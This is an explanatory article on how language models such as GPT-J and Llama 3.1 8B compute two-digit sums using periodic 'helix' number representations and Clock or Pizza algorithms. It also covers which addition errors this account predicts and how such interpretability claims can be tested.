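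A smaller intervention in Llama supports this. Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2 and track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only those two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity (13 and 15 for a sum of 14, for example). Zeroing two neurons is far more selective than filtering frequencies across a whole network, but it also pushes the model towards final-digit errors.

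The other intervention affected size. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the internal state from such questions into ordinary addition prompts. The model then tended to answer 14, as expected, but the probability of 114, a multiple-of-ten error, also rose. In some cases an answer 100 too high became more likely than the correct one. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the copied state contains no information about hundreds because sums of months never get that large.

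### From damage to ordinary mistakes

Removing a component shows how its failure affects the answer. Working backward from an ordinary mistake to the component that failed is less reliable, because different failures can produce the same wrong answer.

Suppose an attention layer brings the wrong first digit to the equals sign, so that the model adds 15 and 83 instead of 15 and 93. Approximation would then favour numbers near 98, and classification would favour numbers ending in 8. Both would work correctly, but the model would answer 98 instead of 108. The error would look just like one from GPT-2-XL without its low frequencies. A system that adds column by column and fails to carry a 1 into the tens also makes errors of exactly ten.

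The filters are also much cruder than the cause of an ordinary mistake needs to be. They delete an entire band of frequencies, whereas a small shift in the logits is enough to produce a wrong answer. Unfiltered GPT-2-XL made only nine errors, too few to tell whether its mistakes resemble those caused by filtering. Prompted models make more mistakes, and most of GPT-J's are off by a multiple of ten, the same pattern that appears when low frequencies are removed. GPT-J's errors could plausibly come from computing the size of the answer incorrectly, but the model may instead be misreading an input.

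Distinguishing these causes requires looking inside a model while it makes an ordinary mistake. Feucht and colleagues did this with questions about months that Llama answers wrongly, such as which month comes twenty months after October. They copied the relevant state into an addition prompt to see which sum it contained. In 63% of these tests, it contained the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For ordinary sums, Štefánik and colleagues similarly measured how often a probe can read the correct answer from some layer of an undamaged model that goes on to give a wrong one.

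## The helix and the Clock computation

The residues of 15 and 93 determine the residue of their sum, but the model represents the two numbers at different tokens and has to combine them. One way is to add angles. Suppose the ten final digits are spaced 36° apart around a circle, like the hours on a ten-hour clock. Then 15 is at 15 × 36° = 540°, which is the same position as 180°, and 93 is at 108°. The angles add up to 288°, and 288/36 = 8, the final digit of 15 + 93 = 108.

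The same procedure works for other periods:

| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, … |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | 3, 8, 13, … |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | 8, 18, 28, … |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° | 8, 108, 208, … |

Adding angles doesn't require the carry step that column addition uses when the digits in a column sum to ten or more, because each circle wraps around independently. In 17 + 25, the circle with a period of 10 gives 252° + 180° = 432°, or 72°, which represents the digit 2. The circle with a period of 100 gives 61.2° + 90° = 151.2°, which represents 42. This second circle encodes the tens and units together, so its tens digit is correct without a carry from the period-10 circle.

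The numbers 8 and 108 fall at the same point on each of the four circles, so a model that adds this way needs at least one more feature, such as a straight line or a wave with a longer period, to determine whether the sum is above or below 100.

Networks represent an angle by its cosine and sine, so they need formulas that turn the cosines and sines of two angles into those of their sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

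sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 180° and 108°, the first formula gives (−1)(−0.31) − (0)(0.95) = 0.31 and the second gives (0)(−0.31) + (−1)(0.95) = −0.95, which are the cosine and sine of 288°. Every term multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other, which is the hard part for a network that mostly computes weighted sums.

Reading off the answer is easier. The score of a candidate digit c is cos(288° − 36°·c), which is 1 for 8, 0.81 for 7 and 9, and −1 for 3. This equals cos 288° · cos(36°·c) + sin 288° · sin(36°·c), so the output matrix can compute it as a weighted sum of cos 288° and sin 288°, which the network already has.

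### Small networks trained on modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this procedure in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 to add the two numbers and output the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised those pairs, and solved the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By then its embeddings consisted mainly of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and the later parts of the network relied on five of these frequencies. Their periods range from about 2.2 to 8.1 and are unrelated to ten, because the task does not involve decimal notation.

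A single wave gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, but the output matrix adds up five waves, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. To check this, Nanda and colleagues measured the MLP's activations along the directions that the output matrix uses. The sine or cosine of the summed angle explained more than 90% of the variance in each direction. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss (the measure of prediction error) by 70%.

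Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure "Clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described an alternative. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. When they replaced the learned attention with a fixed version that weights both numbers equally, the network seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

On the circle with a period of 10, this "Pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between 15, at 180°, and 93, at 108°. The midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 144°, 81% of the way from the centre to the edge. The MLP then doubles the angle to 288°, which is again the digit 8. The doubling is necessary because midpoints on opposite sides of the centre can represent the same final digit of the sum. Two numbers ending in 9 have their midpoint at 324°, and doubling that also gives 288°.

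For a candidate answer c and a circle with period T, with w = 2π/T, the two procedures produce these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 15 + 90, the two numbers are opposite each other on the period-10 circle, so the factor is zero and this circle provides no information about the final digit. Other circles can partly make up for this. The fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate with only one of its circles intact and 91.4% accurate with three. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its logits showed no clear dependence on a − b.

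The Pizza procedure needs something like an absolute value instead of a multiplication, which suits the simple nonlinear functions in MLPs. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input to check that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this doubling as a form of numerical integration.

Later work disputes that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs for a given frequency formed a filled disc, as they would if the network had averaged the embeddings. A pure Clock would have placed them on the disc's edge. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise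 naturally in training.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one strategy in both. Each group of neurons with a shared frequency favours a set of evenly spaced answers, about four apart in one example. Several groups together narrow these down to one, much as the residues of 108 narrow down the candidates.

The two descriptions differ in how a network computes the sum, but in both it ends up with waves whose angle depends on a + b. Finding such waves in a language model therefore does not show which procedure produced them.

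### Numbers as a generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock computation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first needed a formula for how the models represent a single number. They propose that the residual stream at the token for a number a is approximately

helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ,

where B(a) is a list of nine values: the number a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C converts these nine values into a vector the size of the residual stream. With only one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, in which the numbers wind around like a spring while moving steadily along a line. The generalized helix has four circles that share one line. On whole numbers, the sine with a period of 2 is always zero, so only eight of the nine values carry any information.

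The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from peaks in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's internal states after its first layer. The peak at 2 appears in a spectrum of 360 numbers but not in one of 361, perhaps partly because the spectrum of an odd count of numbers has no component with a period of exactly 2. The choice of 100 is partly an assumption. Many long periods were strong in the spectrum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 both for its strength and because people write numbers in base ten.

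The linear part comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, position along the first of these directions grows almost in proportion to the number. When Kantamneni and Tegmark extended the range to 360, they found a sharp jump at 100. They inferred that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space, and limited their problems to inputs below 100. Their fits therefore provide little evidence about how GPT-J would represent 115 in 115 + 93.

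The main test is activation patching, because a formula can fit well without describing anything the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark copied in the vector helix(15), for example, instead of the actual state from a run with 15. The better the formula preserves the information the model uses, the more the patch raises the logit of the correct answer.

They compared the helix with several alternatives. "Circles only" leaves out the linear term. PCA keeps the nine directions that preserve the most variance, without assuming any formula. The polynomial uses the powers of a from 1 to 9. The table shows the largest average rise in the logit at any layer, for addition and five other tasks.

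| Task | Actual state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the actual state, compared with 73% for PCA. PCA is a strong baseline because it works from the states themselves, while the helix reconstructs each state from the number alone. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but does far worse, so the helix's advantage comes from its periodic terms rather than its number of parameters.

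The linear term contributes little here. The circles achieve 82% of the effect without it, probably because the circle with a period of 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. Over this range, a and sin(2πa/100) also have a correlation of about −0.78, which makes it hard for a regression to separate the linear term from the wave. The evidence that GPT-J uses circles for its inputs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it uses a helix in the strict sense.

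Several controls support the fit for addition:

- When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still did better than PCA.
- When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting "helix" had no effect on the answers, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.
- Fits at the second number's token also worked.
- Removing only the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state.

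As a further check, they fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3. The excluded numbers fell roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95.

PCA does better than the helix on three of the other tasks: division, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The equation is the clearest case, because the model only has to repeat a, but the helix recovers just two thirds or so of the effect. GPT-J's number representations evidently contain something that the helix formula leaves out, though addition may not need it. The helix therefore describes only the features used in certain tasks.

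### How GPT-J builds the sum

If GPT-J adds angles, its state at the equals sign should at some point resemble helix(a + b), the same formula applied to the sum, and it does in the middle and later layers. In patching tests, helix(a + b) with nine parameters fits some layers better than a 27-dimensional PCA.

To find out which components produce this state, Kantamneni and Tegmark compared each component's total effect on the logits with its direct effect. The total effect includes the effects of its output through later components, while the direct effect includes only what its output adds directly to the logits. They measured the direct effect with path patching, which copies a state along one route through the network and leaves the other routes unchanged. A component with a large total effect and a small direct effect influences the logits mainly through later layers.

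GPT-J's layers are numbered from 0 to 27, and addition proceeds through them in three stages.

Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads achieves 84% of the effect of patching all of them, so only a few heads matter much for addition. Eleven of the 20 attend to the tokens for a and b and copy their helices to the equals sign. Nine of those eleven are in layers 9 to 14.

**MLPs 14 to 18 build the sum.** Their outputs resemble helix(a + b) more closely with each layer, and most of their effect is indirect. Four attention heads in layers 15 to 18 handle the helices of a, b and a + b together and may help with this step.

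**MLPs 19 to 27 turn the sum into an answer.** More of their effect goes directly to the logits than that of earlier MLPs. Five attention heads, most of them in layers 24 to 26, also pass the sum's helix to the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's wrong answers arise in this last stage.

Eleven of the 28 MLPs (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) account for 95% of the effect of all 28.

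The same division shows up in individual neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effect, about 1% of the total, and fixed all the others at their average values. The model still got 80% of the prompts right. They then modelled each selected neuron's input as a sum of linear terms and waves,

N(a, b) = Σ c_t · t + Σ c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T),

where t stands for a, b or a + b, T is 2, 5, 10 or 100, and the constants c and d differ from neuron to neuron. Replacing the neurons' actual inputs with these fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance. In MLPs 14 to 18, the waves in a and b dominate the fits, and from layer 19 onwards the waves in a + b do.

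This account also suggests how GPT-J distinguishes 8 from 108. Many of the neurons that directly affect the output raise and lower the logits with a period of 200, although their inputs follow one of the four shorter periods. On a circle with a period of 200, the numbers 8 and 108 are opposite each other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this 200-period pattern may separate answers below 100 from those above it.

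The experiments show that MLPs 14 to 18 take in helices of a and b and output a helix of a + b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation in between. They suspect that the neurons implement the angle-addition formulas, which would make the model a true Clock. But the model could get the same output by averaging the inputs and doubling the angle, as in the Pizza procedure. Zhong and colleagues' test could help distinguish the two. If GPT-J averages, the logit of the right answer should be lower for pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on an important circle.

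The Clock description of the computation's inputs and outputs in GPT-J is well supported, but its account of the multiplication step between them is still a conjecture.

### Adding along a line

Addition is a linear operation, so a model that represents numbers along a line could add two numbers by adding their positions, without circles or multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a preliminary test of how well this would work with GPT-J's representations. They took the states for 0 to 99 after the first layer, reduced them to 50 dimensions and fitted a line. They then added the positions of two numbers on the line and counted the result as correct if the nearest number was the true sum.

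The line fitted very well (R² = 0.997). But for sums below 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

A rough calculation shows why. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29. If the line misses 0.3% of the variance, its typical error is √0.003 × 29, or about 1.6. Adding two numbers raises the typical error to about 2.2, but an exact answer requires an error below 0.5. On a circle with a period of 10, noise of the same relative size would shift a point by about 5% of the radius. Neighbouring digits are 62% of the radius apart, so the noise would almost never change the final digit.

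Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore see the circles as a form of error correction that lets a model compute exact sums from imprecise values. This fits what happened when Zhou and colleagues filtered the fast waves out of attention in GPT-2-XL and its answers drifted to nearby numbers. The result doesn't prove that GPT-J learned circles for this reason. Training on ordinary text produces readable residues even without special training on addition, so the circles may have formed first and become useful for sums later.

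### A shared addition module in Llama

Llama 3.1 8B adds more accurately than GPT-J but fits this account less well. The helix fits its input numbers, but helix(a + b) is a "considerably worse fit" at the last token, Subhash Kantamneni writes in a summary of the work. He thinks language models probably combine several algorithms. One suspected cause of the worse fit is that Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate weighted sums of its input, while GPT-J and Pythia have simpler MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" and found neurons in Llama 3 8B that behave differently from those in GPT-J.

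Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18, which fall into groups with different periods. The output of each group points at the angle of the sum, as a Clock computation should produce. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula leaves out two of the groups' periods, 20 and 50, which could be one reason for the weaker fit.

Feucht and colleagues came across these neurons while studying a different kind of question, such as which month comes six months after August. To reach February, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 using decimal circles, rather than moving six steps around the circle in which language models are known to arrange the months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company behind much of the work, breaks this sum into separate problems. The residues of 6 and 8 add up to 0 mod 2, 4 mod 5 and 4 mod 10, and 14 satisfies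 all three.

Llama's accuracy is evidence against it adding months by rotating around a twelve-month circle. It answers every month question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum is larger and the answer wraps around to the next year. Rotation would be equally easy in both cases. Also, at the last token, the answer is already present after layer 18, but the answers are arranged in a circle only in layers 22 to 25.

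To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues trained sets of up to 16 directions in the residual stream so that copying the state along them from one question to another would transfer one part of the question. For example, transferring the "three" from "three months after January" to "one month after July" should change the answer to October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could transfer the starting point or the number of steps with at least 93% success for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, success in transferring the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could transfer the answer instead. For plain sums, they could transfer the answer 97% of the time after the MLP, but each input only 62% to 64% of the time before it, possibly because the two numbers are already partly mixed before they reach the MLP.

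Patching between tasks shows that the tasks share a representation of the sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated month question, Llama tended to answer February. For months, the patch worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40% of the time.

The tasks also share neurons. The criterion that picked out 28 neurons for addition picks out 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28. The table shows how disabling them affects accuracy on questions that cover up to one full cycle.

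| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the MLP set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Without the 28 neurons, Llama's accuracy stays well above chance, so it must have other ways of getting some of these answers. The neurons also mattered when Feucht and colleagues reworded the questions, although Llama did much worse on some of the new wordings even with the neurons intact.

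In the most direct test of the circles, Feucht and colleagues used linear probes, trained only on ordinary sums, to find the cosine and sine of the sum for each period. When they set these values to the angles of a different number, the answers to month, weekday and hour questions changed, on average, to match that number. The decimal circles therefore affect answers in tasks that the probes were not trained on.

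However, steering worked only with the circles enlarged to ten times their natural size, and results varied between questions. It mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked well for "seven months after January". For this reason, Goodfire calls the story compelling but incomplete. Later layers probably also use information about the sum that lies outside these circles.

Weekdays fit this pattern less well. When weekday representations are copied into addition prompts, the sums come out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Yet steering worked best when Feucht and colleagues counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They can't fully explain how Llama numbers the days.

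Gated MLPs are well suited to the Clock computation, although Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that they led Llama away from it. The angle-addition formulas multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, and a gated neuron can compute such a product directly. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons come close to doing this, since one of their two weighted sums depends mainly on the starting time and the other on the number of hours to add. For plain sums like 15 + 93, both weighted sums in every neuron depend on both numbers, so the simple product does not describe them. The combining step is thus easier to locate in Llama than in GPT-J, but its exact formula for ordinary addition is still unknown.

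## Which errors the periodic account implies

If a model picks its answer by adding up waves, some wrong answers should score much higher than others. The scores below illustrate which ones, using assumed weights rather than measurements from any model.

### Scoring the wrong answers to 15 + 93

Give every candidate answer n the score

S(n) = Σ cos(2π(n − 108)/T), summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

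These are the four periods in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J. Every wave counts equally and peaks at the true sum, 108, which therefore gets the maximum score of 4.

| Answer | Off by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 98, 118 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 88, 128 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
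| 58, 158 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 106, 110 | 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 107, 109 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 103, 113 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Only the wave with a period of 100 separates 98 and 118 from 108, and it lowers their scores by 0.19. Even 58 and 158, where that wave is lowest, score higher than any answer with a wrong last digit.

In a real model, the waves won't all peak exactly at the sum. If the peak of the slow wave moves up by more than five numbers, or 18° of its cycle, it is closer to 118 than to 108, and the model answers 118. A fast wave has to be much further off to change the answer by itself. A wave with a period of 5 or 10 has to be off by about 94°, and the wave with a period of 2 has to reverse its sign.

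If the angles on all the circles had random errors with a standard deviation of 10°, the slow wave's error would exceed its 18° limit about 7% of the time, while the fast waves would almost never produce a wrong digit. With modest noise, the most likely wrong answers are therefore 98 and 118.

The score has one obvious defect, which is that 8 also gets 4, tying with 108. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fitted to GPT-J's final logits almost always slopes downward, which favours smaller answers. With these four waves alone, any downward slope would put 8 ahead of 108.

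The 200-period pattern in the output of many GPT-J neurons would prevent this. A wave with that period adds 1 to the score of 108 and subtracts 1 from that of 8, and it only widens the gap to 98 and 118 from 0.19 to 0.24. A linear feature could also work, but not by itself. Suppose the model's final state contains the sum s as a plain number, and the output row for n multiplies it by kn, for some positive constant k. The product ksn simply grows with n. To get a peak, the row must also subtract kn²/2, since

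ksn − kn²/2 = ks²/2 − k(n − s)²/2,

which is largest at n = s.

The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B include two more periods, 20 and 50. Both divide 100, so 8 and 108 would still tie. This is consistent with their patching experiments, in which 114 rose alongside 14.

However, the extra waves change the rest of the ranking. With six equal waves, 108 scores 6, while 98 and 118 drop to 3.12 because they lie at the bottom of the wave with a period of 20. They now rank below 88 and 128, which score 3.50, and 106 and 110, which score 3.27. Apart from the tie with 8, the true sum leads by 2.5 points instead of 0.19, so such a model should make fewer mistakes. Errors of ten rank ahead of these other errors only if the wave with a period of 20 is weak or absent.

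### When a particular wave fails

The next table shows the scores after one or more of the original four waves drop out.

| Missing periods | 108 | Off by 10 | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 4 | Off by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.81 | 2.12 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.81 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 1.16 | −1.05 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.81 | 0.31 | 1.18 | 2.28 | 0.95 |
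| 2 and 10 | 2 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.18 | 1.28 | 1.95 |
| 2, 5 and 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Without the slow wave, all numbers ending in 8 get the same score. With only the slow wave, 107 and 109 score 0.998, almost the same as 108. Zhou and colleagues produced corresponding errors by filtering frequencies out of GPT-2-XL.

The account also makes a sharper prediction about final digits. Since 10 = 2 × 5, a number's residues mod 2 and mod 5 together determine its last digit. For example, 15 + 93 is 108. If a model gets the residue mod 5 right but the parity wrong, its answer must end in 3, and the closest such numbers are 103 and 113, each off by 5. If it gets the parity right but the residue mod 5 wrong, its answer is even but doesn't end in 8.

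The prediction about errors of 5 assumes that the model has no working wave with a period of 10. Such a wave encodes the whole last digit and is at its lowest five numbers from the sum. If the true sum is 108 and only the parity wave is missing, 107 and 109 score 2.12, compared with 0.95 for 103 and 113. If the parity wave is reversed instead, 107 and 109 score 3.12, compared with 2 for 108. Errors of 5 score highest among the errors only if the wave with a period of 10 is missing too. With a reversed parity wave, 103 and 113 then score 2.95, compared with 1 for 108.

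When Feucht and colleagues disabled Llama's parity neurons, the numbers one above and one below the correct sum became more likely. Llama also has neurons with a period of 10, which would explain this result. The simple prediction that a parity failure causes an error of 5 would probably have been wrong for this model.

The parity prediction is more robust for a failure of the mod-5 wave. The strongest candidates with a wrong last digit are then 106 and 110, both even, whether or not the period-10 wave still works.

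### The premises

The ranking depends on three premises: the model picks its answer by adding waves, the waves have comparable weights, and their errors are independent.

The evidence for summed waves is good in some models. In GPT-2-XL, the five strongest waves in the final logits are enough to identify the answer 108. In GPT-J, the strongest period in the final logits is most often 10. But Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that simple sines and cosines don't describe the contributions of individual neurons well, so GPT-J's output is messier than a sum of four cosines.

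*Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports a larger difference between models. Steering the periodic features of Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen value made that value the model's top prediction 52% of the time. In Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model, the same method worked about 5% of the time, which is near chance. Among the directions that carry the result of a calculation, the 11 most wave-like reproduced about 84% of the full patching effect in Llama and about 23% in Gemma. Gemma does have visible periodic features, but there is little support for predictions based only on them in that model.

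It is also doubtful that the waves have comparable weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the periodic features in the number representations that enter GPT-J's first layer, and found that their size roughly increases with the period. If the logits had the same imbalance, 98 and 118 would lose some of their advantage over 106 and 110. But 106 and 110 would overtake them only if the slow wave had about 14 times the weight of each fast wave, which is unlikely because period 10 dominates GPT-J's final logits.

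If the circle's radius doubles and the noise stays the same size, the typical error in the angle halves. Multiple-of-ten errors would then be rarer, but still the most likely kind.

Other parts of the ranking are more fragile. If the parity wave had less than about 81% of the weight of the others, 107 would rank above 106. Some waves may also be noisier than others. In the small transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, probes recovered parity much more reliably than the residue mod 5, but the larger pretrained models they tested showed little difference.

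According to Zhou and colleagues, slow waves are likely to be imprecise because GPT-2-XL does not exactly learn the balance between their sine and cosine parts. This balance determines where a wave peaks.

The idea that errors in different periods are independent has some support in Llama, where the directions for different periods are almost all perpendicular, so an error along one barely changes what later layers read from the others. But an earlier fault can shift all the waves together. If the model reads 93 as 94, every wave peaks at 109 instead of 108, and the final digit is wrong even though no residue feature has failed. The two features that track size in GPT-J are not fully separate either. The direction for the sine with a period of 100 overlaps with the linear direction, so damage to one may affect the other.

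### What counts as a test

Once the errors are known, it is easy to find some that fit the periodic account. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition under which a mechanistic explanation is valid only if it yields testable predictions. A useful test on addition errors has to meet four conditions.

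Zhou et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark have already published GPT-J's errors, so the periodic account's ranking of wrong answers is an explanation after the fact for that model. It can still be a prediction for a model whose errors nobody has examined.

The prediction that at least half of the wrong numbers will have the right last digit can fail, because it sets a numerical threshold. "Many errors will be multiples of ten" is too vague to test, since almost any result could satisfy it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing such thresholds in advance, so that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim after the results fall short of them.

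**Rival accounts predict different errors.** Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that several accounts of a component can be consistent with the same effect of an intervention. They recommend testing cases where the accounts' predictions differ. The predictions differ for 15 + 93, which equals 108. The last digits add up to 8, so there is no carry into the tens. A model that adds column by column could answer 118 by carrying a 1 that isn't there, or 8 by losing the carry into the hundreds, but a single carry mistake can't produce 98. The wave account makes 98 as likely as 118, or more likely if the logits slope downward. However, a column-by-column model could still answer 98 if it misread an input.

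An error pattern supports the periodic account only if it occurs more often than it would by chance. The chance rate is about 10% for wrong answers with the right last digit. When the last digit is wrong, four of the nine possible digits have the right parity and one is five away from the right digit, so the chance rates are about 44% and 11%. If 45% of a model's final-digit errors keep the parity, that is no evidence for a failed mod-5 wave.

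*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a test of this kind on another arithmetic mistake. In long calculations, language models sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign and do everything else correctly. The team used 1,000 cases to find the layers responsible, recorded its predictions and pass marks, and then tested the predictions on 2,253 new cases. It compared each intervention with random ones. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and the paper reports the six that failed.

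Removing a single direction from the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. The same intervention changed almost nothing in Microsoft's Phi-4, even though Agarwal and colleagues had located the sign decision just as clearly there. About 15 layers write the sign in Phi-4, so removing one direction isn't enough.

### Type, frequency and individual problems

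An account can predict what kind of mistakes a model makes, how often it makes them, or which problems it gets wrong. These predictions need different amounts of information.

Predicting the type of error requires the fewest assumptions, because multiple-of-ten errors come first over a wide range of weights and noise levels. Their frequency is far more sensitive to the noise. If the angle of the slow wave had a standard deviation of 5°, about 0.03% of answers would pass the 18° limit, compared with 7% at 10° and 23% at 15°. Deriving an error rate from the waves therefore requires measuring the noise in the model.

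*AI-rithmetic* (2026) offers a rival account that predicts how often errors occur. It studies long additions and counts "close carries", where a column's sum is just below or just above the threshold for a carry. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and five close carries, that is about 90%. The formula predicts that problems with more close carries fail more often, but not which of two problems with five close carries will fail.

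The wave score can't rank problems by difficulty because it depends only on the distance between a candidate and the true sum. For example, it has the same shape for 15 + 93 as for 42 + 66. Predicting individual failures requires something that varies with the inputs.

With the Pizza procedure, the likelihood of an error would depend on the difference between the two addends, because the procedure multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on a − b. On the circle with a period of 100, this factor is 0.77 for 15 + 93 but zero for 20 + 70. The period-100 component would therefore give no information about the size of the second sum, and the model would be more likely to answer 80 or 100 instead of 90.

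*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the use of unusual failures to judge explanations among the field's unsolved problems. The periodic account is specific enough to try this. It makes the following predictions for short sums that a model answers in a single token:

1. **Right last digit.** Most wrong numbers end in the correct digit, compared with about 10% by chance.
2. **Small multiples first.** Errors of 10 are more common than errors of 20, which are more common than errors of 30. In a model with a strong wave of period 20, errors of 20 are more common than errors of 10.
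3. **A second peak at 100.** Errors of exactly 100 are more common than errors of 50, because only the feature that separates the hundreds has to fail.
4. **Low answers.** If a model's logits slope downward, it gives answers that are ten too low more often than answers that are ten too high.
5. **No link to carries.** Multiple-of-ten errors are equally common whether or not the last digits of the two numbers add up to ten or more.
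6. **Parity survives a mod-5 failure.** If only the mod-5 wave fails, final-digit errors keep the right parity, compared with four in nine by chance.
7. **Errors of 5 need two failures.** If the parity wave fails and no wave of period 10 is working, final-digit errors are off by 5, compared with one in nine by chance for a last digit five away. If the wave of period 10 works, they are off by 1.
8. **A visible size error.** When a model answers 98 instead of 108, the fast waves in its late layers still point to a last digit of 8, while the slow wave is more than 18° off. If noise is the cause, many of these angles lie just past the limit. If the model misread 93 as 83, they cluster at 36°, the position of 98.
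9. **Difficult pairs.** If the model averages its inputs, multiple-of-ten errors are most common for numbers about 50 apart.

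## Errors models make on short additions

Most published figures on short-addition errors are for models released between 2021 and 2023. Zhou and colleagues tested five such models, as well as their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, and reported what share of each model's errors were multiples of ten.

| Model | Developer and year | Worked examples in the prompt | Errors that were multiples of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
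| GPT-J | EleutherAI, 2021 | 4 | 93% |
| Phi-2 | Microsoft, 2023 | 4 | 73% |
| PaLM-2 | Google, 2023 | none | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI, 2022 | none | 100% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | none | 100% |

When these five models were wrong, they usually had the right final digit and the wrong magnitude. The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch made the opposite error, as a system that only estimates sums would.

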